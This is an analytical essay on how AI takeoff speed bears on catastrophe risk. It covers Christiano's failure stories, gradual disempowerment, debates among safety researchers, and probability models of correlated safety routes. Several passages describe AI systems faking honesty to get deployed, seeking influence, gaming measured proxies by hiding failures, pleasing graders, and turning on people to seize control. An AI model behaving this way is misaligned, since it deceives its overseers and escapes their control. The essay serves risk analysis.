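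Success in safety research can also make takeoff faster. Anthropic plans to start training its next model in January if it is satisfied with its safety work by then. If AI systems help it finish that work sooner, it will have less reason to wait.

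## How things can go wrong when progress is slow

A slow takeoff would give people more time but could still end in catastrophe. Paul Christiano, who proposed the output test for a slow takeoff, described how this could happen in *What failure looks like* (2019). He doubts that a malicious AI will surprise its creators and quickly defeat everyone. He thinks it more likely that people will lose control after AI has spread throughout the economy. He writes that fast progress would make this more dangerous, but that he is scared "even if we have several years".

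### Getting what we measure

Trial and error works well for goals that people can measure quickly. A campaign can test thousands of messages to find the one that persuades Bob to vote for Alice. It can't find out in the same way whether voting for Alice would help create the society Bob wants. Christiano expects machine learning to widen this gap, because it makes trial and error much more powerful. In his story, things go wrong roughly like this:

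1. People give AI systems measurable stand-ins for what they want, such as profit for value to customers, or low reported crime for safety.
2. For a while the stand-ins work, and people get richer.
3. The systems find ways to improve the numbers that help nobody. An AI running a police force, for example, might suppress complaints and hide the force's failures.
4. People notice some of this, choose better measures and ban particular tricks.
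5. The whole arrangement becomes too complicated for people to correct, so they give that job to AI as well and judge it by yet another measure.
6. Large-scale reforms fail because millions of AI systems are pursuing goals that the reforms would obstruct.

Christiano thinks there may never be a moment when most people agree that things have gone wrong. The gains are real at first, and the early problems look like ordinary corporate lobbying. Voters may sense that something is wrong and demand reform without knowing what to reform. A country that sharply slows AI development falls behind its rivals economically and militarily.

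Step 4 is much like iterative alignment carried out by a whole society. It works only while people can tell good results from results that merely look good, so a longer takeoff doesn't help much once they lose that ability.

### Systems that seek influence

Christiano's other story ends abruptly, even though AI improves gradually. In it, training happens to produce a system that seeks influence for its own sake. The system tries to score well because developers deploy the systems that score well. If they favour systems that seem honest and helpful, this one will seem honest and helpful too.

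Such systems at first gain influence by being useful. A few fail badly, such as when an automated company steals its customers' money, and people fix those failures. But Christiano points out that if people are good at catching small failures, they may never see a medium-sized one that persuades them to take expensive precautions. Iterative alignment could then work often enough that people don't get the warning signs they need.

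Meanwhile, society automates more of its police, armies and industry, until it could no longer recover from many systems failing at once. A war or a serious cyberattack then causes the first failures. The influence-seeking systems stop cooperating, because they now have more to gain from controlling what comes after the disaster.

A country can lose the ability to cope without AI even if AI capability never jumps. Suppose it can cope as long as AI does no more than 40 per cent of its essential work. If the share is 10 per cent today and rises by five points a year, the country could survive a total AI failure for the next six years, but not in the seventh. Nobody would notice anything different about the seventh year unless AI failed.

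It is unclear how often training would produce such systems. Christiano finds it very plausible that they would appear by default, but he also suggests that because training changes systems little by little, it might teach them roughly the right goals before they are sophisticated enough to gain anything by faking. The experiment in which later versions of o3 cared more about pleasing their grader is mildly discouraging, although a system that wants a good score doesn't necessarily want lasting power.

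Carl Shulman objected that Christiano's wording misleads readers into thinking that no robot armies seize control in these stories. By that stage every serious army would be robotic, so people who lost control of AI would face an army they couldn't beat. On this reading, the slow story differs from the traditional one mainly in how the AIs got their weapons.

### Gradual disempowerment

Christiano's stories assume that developers fail to make AI do what they intend. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that people could lose nearly all their influence even if each AI system did what it was told.

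Kulveit and colleagues start by asking why economies, governments and cultures serve people as well as they do. They think people's ability to vote, strike and choose what to buy matters less than the fact that these institutions can't run without people. In the US, workers receive about 60 per cent of national output, and consumer spending makes up about 70 per cent. Governments need taxpayers, and soldiers willing to follow orders. Even a harmful ideology needs living believers, which limits how much damage it can do.

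AI could remove each of these constraints:

- **The economy.** Companies that keep people in charge lose to companies that don't. Wages eventually fall, and with them the power of ordinary customers to decide what companies produce.
- **The state.** A government that lives on taxes from AI companies has less reason to listen to its citizens, as already happens in some countries that live on oil. Automated police don't refuse orders.
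- **Culture.** AI systems can create and spread ideas among themselves, including ideas that would once have died out with the communities they ruined.

Kulveit and colleagues warn that using one of these institutions to repair another can backfire. For example, if a government pays an income to everyone who has lost a job to AI, it saves them from poverty but leaves them dependent on a government that no longer needs them.

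People can keep getting richer as they lose control, so there may be no obvious moment to object. In one simplified model in the paper, wages rise during the early years of automation and collapse shortly before it is complete. Even if wages don't collapse, people's share of the economy could become tiny. The table is based on assumed growth of 5 per cent a year in the part of the economy people control and 30 per cent in the part AI controls.

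| Year | Controlled by people | Controlled by AI | People's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 95 | 5 | 95% |
| 10 | 155 | 69 | 69% |
| 20 | 252 | 950 | 21% |
| 30 | 411 | 13,100 | 3% |

People become more than four times as rich over the 30 years, without a bad year. By the end, though, AI systems could easily outbid them for land and energy, and Kulveit and colleagues fear that necessities could then become unaffordable.

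Thirty years may also be too long an estimate. Mowshowitz notes in *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI* that "gradual" might mean only a few years, just as a "slow" takeoff can be quite short.

Warning signs are much less useful when control is lost gradually. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) classifies gradual loss of control as a risk with no single agent behind it and no single defining event. A company can investigate a break-in by its AI agents, but nobody would open an investigation because a few thousand firms let AI choose their suppliers in a year when wages rose.

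Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking how much of the economy AI controls, taxing AI revenue and requiring human oversight of critical decisions. They expect such limits to be stopgaps, because the more money a limit costs, the harder companies and countries will try to get around it. They say nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping the process.

### Whether people would let it happen

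The most common reply is that well-aligned AI would prevent all this, because anyone who was losing influence could ask their AI what was going to happen and what to do about it. In the discussion of *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, one of the paper's authors answered that even perfectly loyal AI advisers might not solve collective action problems. If several states in an arms race each had a brilliant AI diplomat, the diplomats might negotiate peace or compete to make more sophisticated threats. The author wasn't certain which, and said it depends on whether such problems get easier or harder as everyone gets smarter.

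Another reply is that somebody will own the AI. Wiblin pointed out to David Duvenaud, a co-author of *Gradual Disempowerment*, that the profits would still go to people. In a LessWrong discussion of the paper, a critic expected shareholders to become enormously rich, and asked why no politician would win an election by opposing projects that left voters starving. The critic feared that a few people would end up with all the power, but not that everyone would lose it.

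A defender of the paper replied that when people can't work, ownership is less secure than it looks. A worker who loses their savings can still earn a living, but a pensioner who loses a pension may starve. This is a good reason to worry about anyone who depends on the state to protect their property, but it doesn't explain why the people who control the state would lose power too.

Tom Davidson accepts parts of the argument about gradual disempowerment, but he thinks the convincing versions involve either misaligned AI or a small group of people taking power. In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, he writes that it could be a grave mistake not to hand decisions to aligned AI, since people are often selfish, closed-minded and incompetent. He also asks why people couldn't deal with gradual problems as they emerge, and contrasts these with a coup or an AI takeover, which people might notice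 too late.

Kulveit expects AI systems to serve institutions more than the people nominally in charge of them. He gave the example of Britain's tax authority, which still collects money in the king's name although the king has no real say in how the government spends it. A critic pointed out that British kings lost their power through open conflict. Charles I was executed, and Parliament's side later overthrew James II. If the comparison holds, gradual disempowerment would include some very noticeable conflicts.

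Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, makes a more general version of this objection, arguing that the gradual scenarios are full of feedback that makes matters worse but have almost none that makes them better. People react to what they expect as well as to what has happened, which is how a rumour can cause a run on a healthy bank. Jedlička therefore expects serious conflict over AI, perhaps well before AI has the abilities people fear, and thinks this conflict could redirect or reverse AI's spread.

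This makes a smooth slide into powerlessness less likely, but resistance could still fail. Christiano's story already includes angry voters and countries that try to stop. Jedlička's argument also suggests that even a very gradual rise in capability could bring sudden political upheaval instead of the calm period that many people hope to use for safety research.

### Ten more years

Some pessimists think a slow takeoff would fail for a simpler reason: alignment is too hard. Shlegeris thought Yudkowsky would expect disaster even after a ten-year pause with human-level AI available to help. Shlegeris disagreed with that view, and thought anyone who held it must also believe that aligning superintelligence would take something extraordinary.

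The participant who thought this reading was overstated explained why Yudkowsky would probably still bet on failure, despite the better odds. Safe, nearly human-level AI could do useful work, but researchers would probably not do what was necessary to keep it under control for so long. Somebody would also have to solve difficult conceptual problems, which the participant called "technical philosophy", and AI companies were not working in remotely the right direction. Even with a lot of careful help from AI, ten years would be a rather short time.

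Yudkowsky didn't take part in this exchange, so both accounts of his views are other people's interpretations. The participant was personally about 60 per cent confident that alignment requires a major piece of philosophy that people can only partly delegate to AI and that takes significant calendar time. The participant thought even a 15 per cent chance of this was enough to justify an indefinite pause. Shlegeris replied that if the chance were 15 per cent, it could easily be best to work on the other 85 per cent of cases, because the world was unlikely to agree to such a pause.

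A third participant thought 1,000 years of research would be reasonable. For someone with that view, a five-year takeoff and a five-month one are both far too short.

### Dragons that grow slowly

Yudkowsky doesn't think gradual progress solves the problem. In the comments on MIRI's *The Problem*, an essay on the risk of extinction from AI, he imagined a city raising a dragon that will one day be strong enough to burn the city down. Whatever people learn from the dragon as a baby has to hold for the adult, whether it grows up in a day or a decade. Raising a hundred dragons that mature at different rates doesn't remove the problem either.

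His case for doom therefore doesn't depend on a fast takeoff, as Harms also told Collier. A fast takeoff would make matters worse by leaving less time to study AI while it is still weak, but people would face the same untested step after a slow takeoff.

Shlegeris agreed that the step carries some risk but saw no argument that people would probably fail. He noted that a machine built in America usually works in Australia. He wanted to know the size of the gap between the level of capability at which AI systems start plotting against people and the level at which they could win.

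Suppose that each system scores a third higher than the last on the invented index, and that a system could defeat humanity at 600. If systems start plotting at 250, developers get three, at 316, 422 and 562, that plot but can't win, and can test remedies on them. If systems don't start plotting until 1,500, developers get three, at 750, 1,000 and 1,333, that could win but don't want to, and these could help align the next one. People get neither benefit only if the two levels are close together. Shlegeris admitted that his argument wasn't very robust, and he didn't expect things to go wrong only one at a time.

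Yudkowsky replied with a hypothetical example in which two dozen things change between AI that can't kill everyone and AI that can. Researchers see early signs of twelve and imagine another six in advance, which leaves six surprises. If a third of their solutions fail because of the surprises, everyone dies.

One reader asked why the failure of a third of the solutions should be fatal. If people had six safeguards, each with an independent two-thirds chance of working, their chance of survival would be 9 per cent if they needed all six and about 99.9 per cent if they needed only one. The second figure is much too optimistic because an intelligent opponent might find a weakness that all six share, but Yudkowsky's example doesn't show that the first is closer to the truth.

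Shlegeris also doubted that so many things would change at once if progress were gradual. *What the discontinuity is, if not FOOM?* (FOOM is slang for an explosive takeoff) collects similar complaints from several reviewers of Yudkowsky and Soares's book. It also argues that the dragon story assumes the break between weak and strong AI that it is supposed to explain. That goes a bit too far, since an AI's opportunities can change even if its abilities hardly do. But the story shows only that people can't rehearse the final step, and further arguments are needed to show that they will probably fail it.

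The two sides also disagree about how much a few years would help. One of the essay's editors was about 70 per cent confident that most of its points also hold in a slow takeoff. Shlegeris, a critic from Redwood Research, thought that three years with roughly human-level AI would make a takeover only a third as likely. MIRI's research leaders put the risk of extinction at more than 90 per cent without an aggressive policy response. A third of that is about 30 per cent, close to Shlegeris's estimate of 35 per cent for a takeover.

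### What a longer takeoff can cost

Rob Bensinger, the main author of *The Problem*, has said that two and a half years of work with AI as good as human scientists would hardly change his estimate of the risk. He said six years of safe work would start to make a significant difference, but by then more developers would have the technology, and each would have less time to spend on safety before a competitor deployed something dangerous.

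More developers also mean more opportunities for misuse. Suppose that every developer with dangerous AI has a 1 per cent chance each year of causing a catastrophe or letting someone else cause one. With three developers and a takeoff lasting one year, the total risk is about 3 per cent. With an average of 20 developers over five years, it is 63 per cent. To get back to 3 per cent, each developer would have to become about 33 times safer. The extra years might allow that if governments used them to write rules and defenders used them to prepare.

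Society's dependence on AI also grows with time, and Christiano expects that reducing reliance on fragile AI systems could be very expensive once it has built up. One participant in the debate looked at past cases of people abandoning a dangerous technology and found that most either involved visible, continuing harm or required people to give up little. Countries restricted the pesticide DDT after it nearly wiped out several species of birds, and airships were already losing to aeroplanes before their famous accidents. The same participant worried that warnings about AI would sound more alarmist with every year that passed without a catastrophe. That reaction would be partly reasonable, since a safe year is some evidence of safety, but it is weak evidence about systems that nobody has built yet.

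The participant still concluded that a slow takeoff is more likely to go well overall, if institutions are competent or lucky enough to use the time. Owen Cotton-Barratt and Toby Ord reached the same conclusion with more confidence in an essay for the Global Priorities Project. They argued that safety research becomes several times more valuable once researchers can see what kind of AI they face. They also thought that public concern about AI could rival concern about climate change, which might lead to hundreds of times as much safety work. They weren't sure whether having many developers is good overall, but noted that it would help preserve the existing balance of power and make a single faulty AI less dangerous.

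The estimate of "hundreds of times" as much work is a guess, and it depends on people recognizing the danger and remaining able to act on it. Gradual disempowerment could undermine both assumptions. But even if people did only a tenth of the extra work, they would do tens of times as much as before, so the case for preferring a slow takeoff doesn't depend on the full figure. That case would be weakest if Yudkowsky were right that most of the work would go in the wrong direction.

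Cotton-Barratt and Ord recommend pushing for a slow takeoff whenever its speed can be influenced. They even suggest it might be worth preferring AI modelled on the brain, which would be harder to understand and control but perhaps also slower to improve itself. Byrnes expects brain-like AI to cause the fastest takeoff, so anyone who followed this suggestion could end up with AI that was both harder to control and quicker to escape control. Cotton-Barratt and Ord advise safety researchers to prepare mainly for a fast takeoff, because far fewer people would have time to work on the problem if one happened.

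## How much a shared precondition changes the odds

Three hopes seem much safer than one when only one has to work, unless a single event, such as a fast takeoff, would defeat all three. The examples below show how much difference this makes, using illustrative probabilities because nobody has measured the real ones.

### Backups that fail together

Engineers have the same problem with backup equipment. In *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)*, Rausand and Lundteigen describe common-cause failures as multiple failures with a shared cause, and warn that they can undo the benefit of redundancy. A flood, for example, could disable every backup pump in a basement, much as one flawed assumption could make several safety studies wrong. The nuclear industry has led the study of such failures, and American nuclear regulators published the first guideline on modelling them in 1975.

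In *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, Dung and Mai (2025) apply this reasoning to AI safety. If ten techniques each have a 10 per cent chance of failing, the chance that all ten fail is 1 in 10 billion if the failures are independent, but 1 in 10 if the techniques always fail together.

### Three routes in 1,000 futures

Suppose takeoff has a 0.6 chance of being slow. Each of three routes works with probability 0.5 if takeoff is slow and never works if it is fast. In a slow takeoff, whether one route works has no effect on the others. Each route then has a 0.3 chance overall.

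The probability that at least one route works is 0.6 × (1 − 0.5³), or 0.525. Treating the routes as independent would overstate it as 0.66, because multiplying the three 0.7 chances of failure gives only a 0.34 chance that all three fail. The table shows the outcomes in 1,000 possible futures.

| Routes that work | Futures, if routes were independent | Futures, with the shared precondition |
|---|---|---|
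| None | 343 | 475 |
| One | 441 | 225 |
| Two | 189 | 225 |
| Three | 27 | 75 |

Each column totals 900 successes. With the shared precondition, they all fall in the slow futures and none in the 400 fast ones. People in the slow futures therefore often have two or three working routes when they need only one.

Adding routes helps less and less. With ten routes instead of three, the calculation that assumes the routes are independent gives 0.97, while the correct figure is just under 0.6. The correct figure can't exceed 0.6, however many routes people add, because every route fails in a fast takeoff.

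The shared precondition has the opposite effect for a pessimist who thinks all three routes have to work, raising the chance of a good outcome from 0.027 to 0.075. The chance is still very low, but it rises because the routes are more likely to succeed together. In the terms of *Conjunctive vs. disjunctive risk models*, this pessimist has a disjunctive model, in which any one failure causes disaster, while an optimist who needs only one route has a conjunctive model, in which disaster requires every route to fail.

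One way to avoid the optimist's mistake is to estimate each route's chance assuming the earlier ones have failed. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne do this in *AI Survival Stories* for four ways humanity might survive: scientific barriers stop AI from becoming extremely powerful, people ban the research, AI systems' goals keep them from destroying humanity, or people reliably detect and disable the dangerous systems. If each has a 50 per cent chance once the earlier ones have failed, the risk of destruction is about 6 per cent. If each has a 10 per cent chance, the risk is about 66 per cent, and at 90 per cent each it is 1 in 10,000.

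For the three routes, this method gives the first a 0.3 chance of success. If that route fails, the probability of a fast takeoff rises from 0.4 to 0.57, so the second route's chance is only 0.21. If the second also fails, the probability of a fast takeoff rises to 0.73, and the third route's chance is 0.14. Multiplying the three chances of failure gives 0.475, as in the table. The method therefore works only if people remember to lower the later estimates.

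### Routes that survive a fast takeoff

A route might still succeed in a fast takeoff. If each route has a 0.1 chance of doing so, its overall chance rises to 0.34. The probability that at least one succeeds is then 0.63, compared with 0.71 if the routes were independent.

The fixed ceiling of 0.6 also disappears. Ten such routes would give a 0.86 chance of success if their small chances in a fast takeoff were independent of each other, though ten separate routes may be hard to find. The ceiling therefore depends on the strong claim that a fast takeoff leaves the routes no chance at all. A pessimist who argues only that a fast takeoff would make each route much harder has not shown that there is a ceiling.

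In the strict case, adding a fourth route that works with probability 0.2 at any takeoff speed raises the chance of success from 0.525 to 0.62. Such a route might exist if alignment training carries over to much stronger systems. A fourth route that needs a slow takeoff, like the first three, would raise the chance only to 0.56, even though that route has a 0.3 chance overall. The route with the 0.3 chance is the better choice on its own, but the one with the 0.2 chance adds more than twice as much to the existing three.

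Dung and Mai similarly think researchers should often prefer a technique that fails under different conditions from the others, even if it is less reliable by itself.

### When speed is the main crux

If every optimistic scenario depended on a slow takeoff, making a slow takeoff more likely should raise the odds of a good outcome more than improving the routes would. The table compares the two effects in the strict case, without the fourth route.

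| | Routes start at 0.5 | Routes start at 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Starting chance of success | 0.525 | 0.16 |
| Slow takeoff rises from 0.6 to 0.9 | 0.79 | 0.24 |
| Each route's chance rises by 0.2 | 0.58 | 0.39 |
| Both changes | 0.88 | 0.59 |

The change in takeoff speed multiplies the chance of success by 1.5 in both columns. Improving the routes helps more when they are weak. In a slow takeoff, three routes that each have a 0.1 chance of working give a 27 per cent chance of success, and raising each to 0.3 lifts this to 66 per cent. Three routes at 0.5 already give an 87.5 per cent chance, which leaves little room for improvement.

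The two changes are equally valuable when each route starts at about 0.23, though that number depends on the sizes of the changes being compared.

Another test is to ask what people would believe if they learned how fast takeoff would be. For example, an optimist and two pessimists might all accept the strict case but give different probabilities.

| | Chance that takeoff is slow | Chance of each route, if slow | Chance of success | Chance of success, if takeoff is known to be slow |
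|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimist | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.88 | 0.97 |
| Pessimist about speed | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.29 | 0.97 |
| Pessimist about alignment | 0.9 | 0.05 | 0.13 | 0.14 |

If all three learned that takeoff would be slow, the optimist and the pessimist about speed would agree completely, but the gap between the optimist and the pessimist about alignment would grow from 75 to 83 percentage points. Speed is therefore the main source of disagreement only between people who think the routes would probably work given time.

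Shah resembles the optimist, because he put the chance of doom at 70 per cent in a discontinuous takeoff and far lower otherwise. Yudkowsky resembles the pessimist about alignment if he would expect disaster even after a ten-year pause.

If the three people learned that takeoff would be fast, they would all put the chance of an optimistic scenario at zero, and the pessimists would win the argument. This may be why the claim that everything depends on speed sounds so convincing. But a slow takeoff would not be enough to prove the optimists right.

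Real estimates rarely isolate the effect of speed. In *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk*, Greenblatt (2025) puts the risk of an AI takeover at 7 per cent if strong international cooperation allows ten years of work on safety, and at 75 per cent if hardly anyone makes an effort. Time seems to matter a great deal, but the two cases also differ in political will and the amount of safety work. The comparison is therefore closer to the row with both changes than to the row where only speed improves.

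### What forecasters disagreed about

In 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute looked for questions that would explain why people disagree about AI risk. It brought together 11 people concerned about AI and 11 sceptics, most of them "superforecasters" with excellent records of prediction. After eight weeks of reading and discussion, the concerned group put the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20 per cent, and the sceptics put it at 0.12 per cent (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk*).

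The participants looked for cruxes that events would settle by 2030. One of the best was whether METR or a similar group would find that AI had developed dangerous capabilities, such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. They expected the answer to shrink a typical gap between a concerned participant and a sceptic by roughly 5 per cent, from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5.

Rosenberg and colleagues found four longer-term reasons for the disagreement:

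- how long it will take AI to far surpass humans in all relevant domains
- how often AI systems will develop goals that could lead to human extinction
- whether killing everyone would remain difficult for an advanced AI
- how well society will respond to the dangers

Only the first is about pace, but it may explain a lot. Both groups thought AI would very probably outperform people in more than 95 per cent of economically relevant domains by 2100. Yet the concerned group's median date for AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, while the sceptics' was 2450, so most sceptics seem to have expected an extremely long takeoff. The groups' estimates were much closer for a wider range of severe harms over the next thousand years, with the concerned group at 40 per cent and the sceptics at 30 per cent.

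This suggests pace was an important part of the dispute, but the study didn't measure how much of the gap would close if everyone knew the speed of takeoff. Also, most of the sceptics were generalist forecasters, who may disagree with the concerned group for different reasons than an optimistic safety researcher would.

Two people can disagree widely even when the answer to a single question would settle their disagreement, because they may not know the answer. The optimist and the pessimist about speed are 58 points apart, but they would agree completely if they knew the speed of takeoff. Rosenberg and colleagues doubt that any single question could greatly reduce a large disagreement, arguing that people who had such a question would already disagree less, but this example shows that they need not.

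### Different kinds of slowness

The three hopes don't all depend on the same kind of slow takeoff, although the calculations so far treat it as one thing. A sudden jump could defeat all three. Small steps in quick succession might defeat only the hope that depends on warning signs, if AI speeds up both fixing failures and safety research enough to keep pace.

Suppose a slow takeoff means small steps over a long time, and still has a probability of 0.6. Fast takeoffs are split equally between quick small steps and sudden jumps, so each has a probability of 0.2. Each route has a 0.5 probability of working in the kinds of takeoff where it can work at all.

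| Kind of takeoff | Probability | Routes that can work | Chance that at least one works |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small steps over a long time | 0.6 | All three | 0.875 |
| Small steps in quick succession | 0.2 | Iterative alignment and AI-assisted safety research | 0.75 |
| Sudden jump | 0.2 | None | 0 |

The overall chance of success rises from 0.525 to 0.675, although no route has become more reliable in a slow takeoff. The maximum chance of success from adding more routes of these kinds rises from 0.6 to 0.8.

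The chance of success in this example also depends heavily on which kind of slowness people try to bring about. It would rise to 0.825 if developers could turn every sudden jump into a quick series of small steps, but only to 0.70 if governments could stretch every quick series of small steps over a longer period.

That comparison depends on how well AI-assisted safety research keeps pace. If the two routes still open in a quick takeoff each had only a 0.2 chance of working, the starting figure would be 0.60. Slowing down the quick takeoffs would then raise it to 0.70, and smoothing out the jumps would raise it to 0.67. People who doubt that safety research can keep pace therefore have more reason to care about calendar time.

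A plan is better protected if its parts depend on different things. *We need breadth-first AI safety plans* (2026) recommends one action that works under a certain condition, a second that works even if that condition fails, and a third that works if the first two conditions both fail. It criticizes Google's 2025 safety plan for requiring at least eight conditions to hold together. If eight conditions were independent and each had a 90 per cent chance of holding, all eight would hold only 43 per cent of the time. If the three routes each depended on a separate, independent condition with a probability of 0.6, the 0.66 from the original calculation, which assumed independence, would be correct.

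Conditions that look separate can have a common cause, and a single label can cover several different conditions. Dung and Mai checked seven alignment techniques against seven conditions that might defeat them, in an analysis they call highly exploratory. They judged four of the techniques vulnerable to "extreme or discontinuous" progress in AI capabilities and were unsure about a fifth. But only two of the four, feedback from another AI and supervision by a weaker model, are vulnerable mainly to large jumps, because they could fail if the new system were far ahead of the one judging it. The other two, human feedback and debates between AIs in front of a human judge, would fail once AI became too capable for people to judge, even if progress were gradual.

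More of the techniques share a different weakness. Dung and Mai think six of the seven could fail if AI systems generalize from their alignment training in dangerous ways. Suppose the three routes also need this training to generalize safely, and the chance that it does is 0.5 at any takeoff speed. The chance of success then falls from 0.675 to 0.34. Even if a slow, continuous takeoff were certain, the chance of success would rise only to 0.44.
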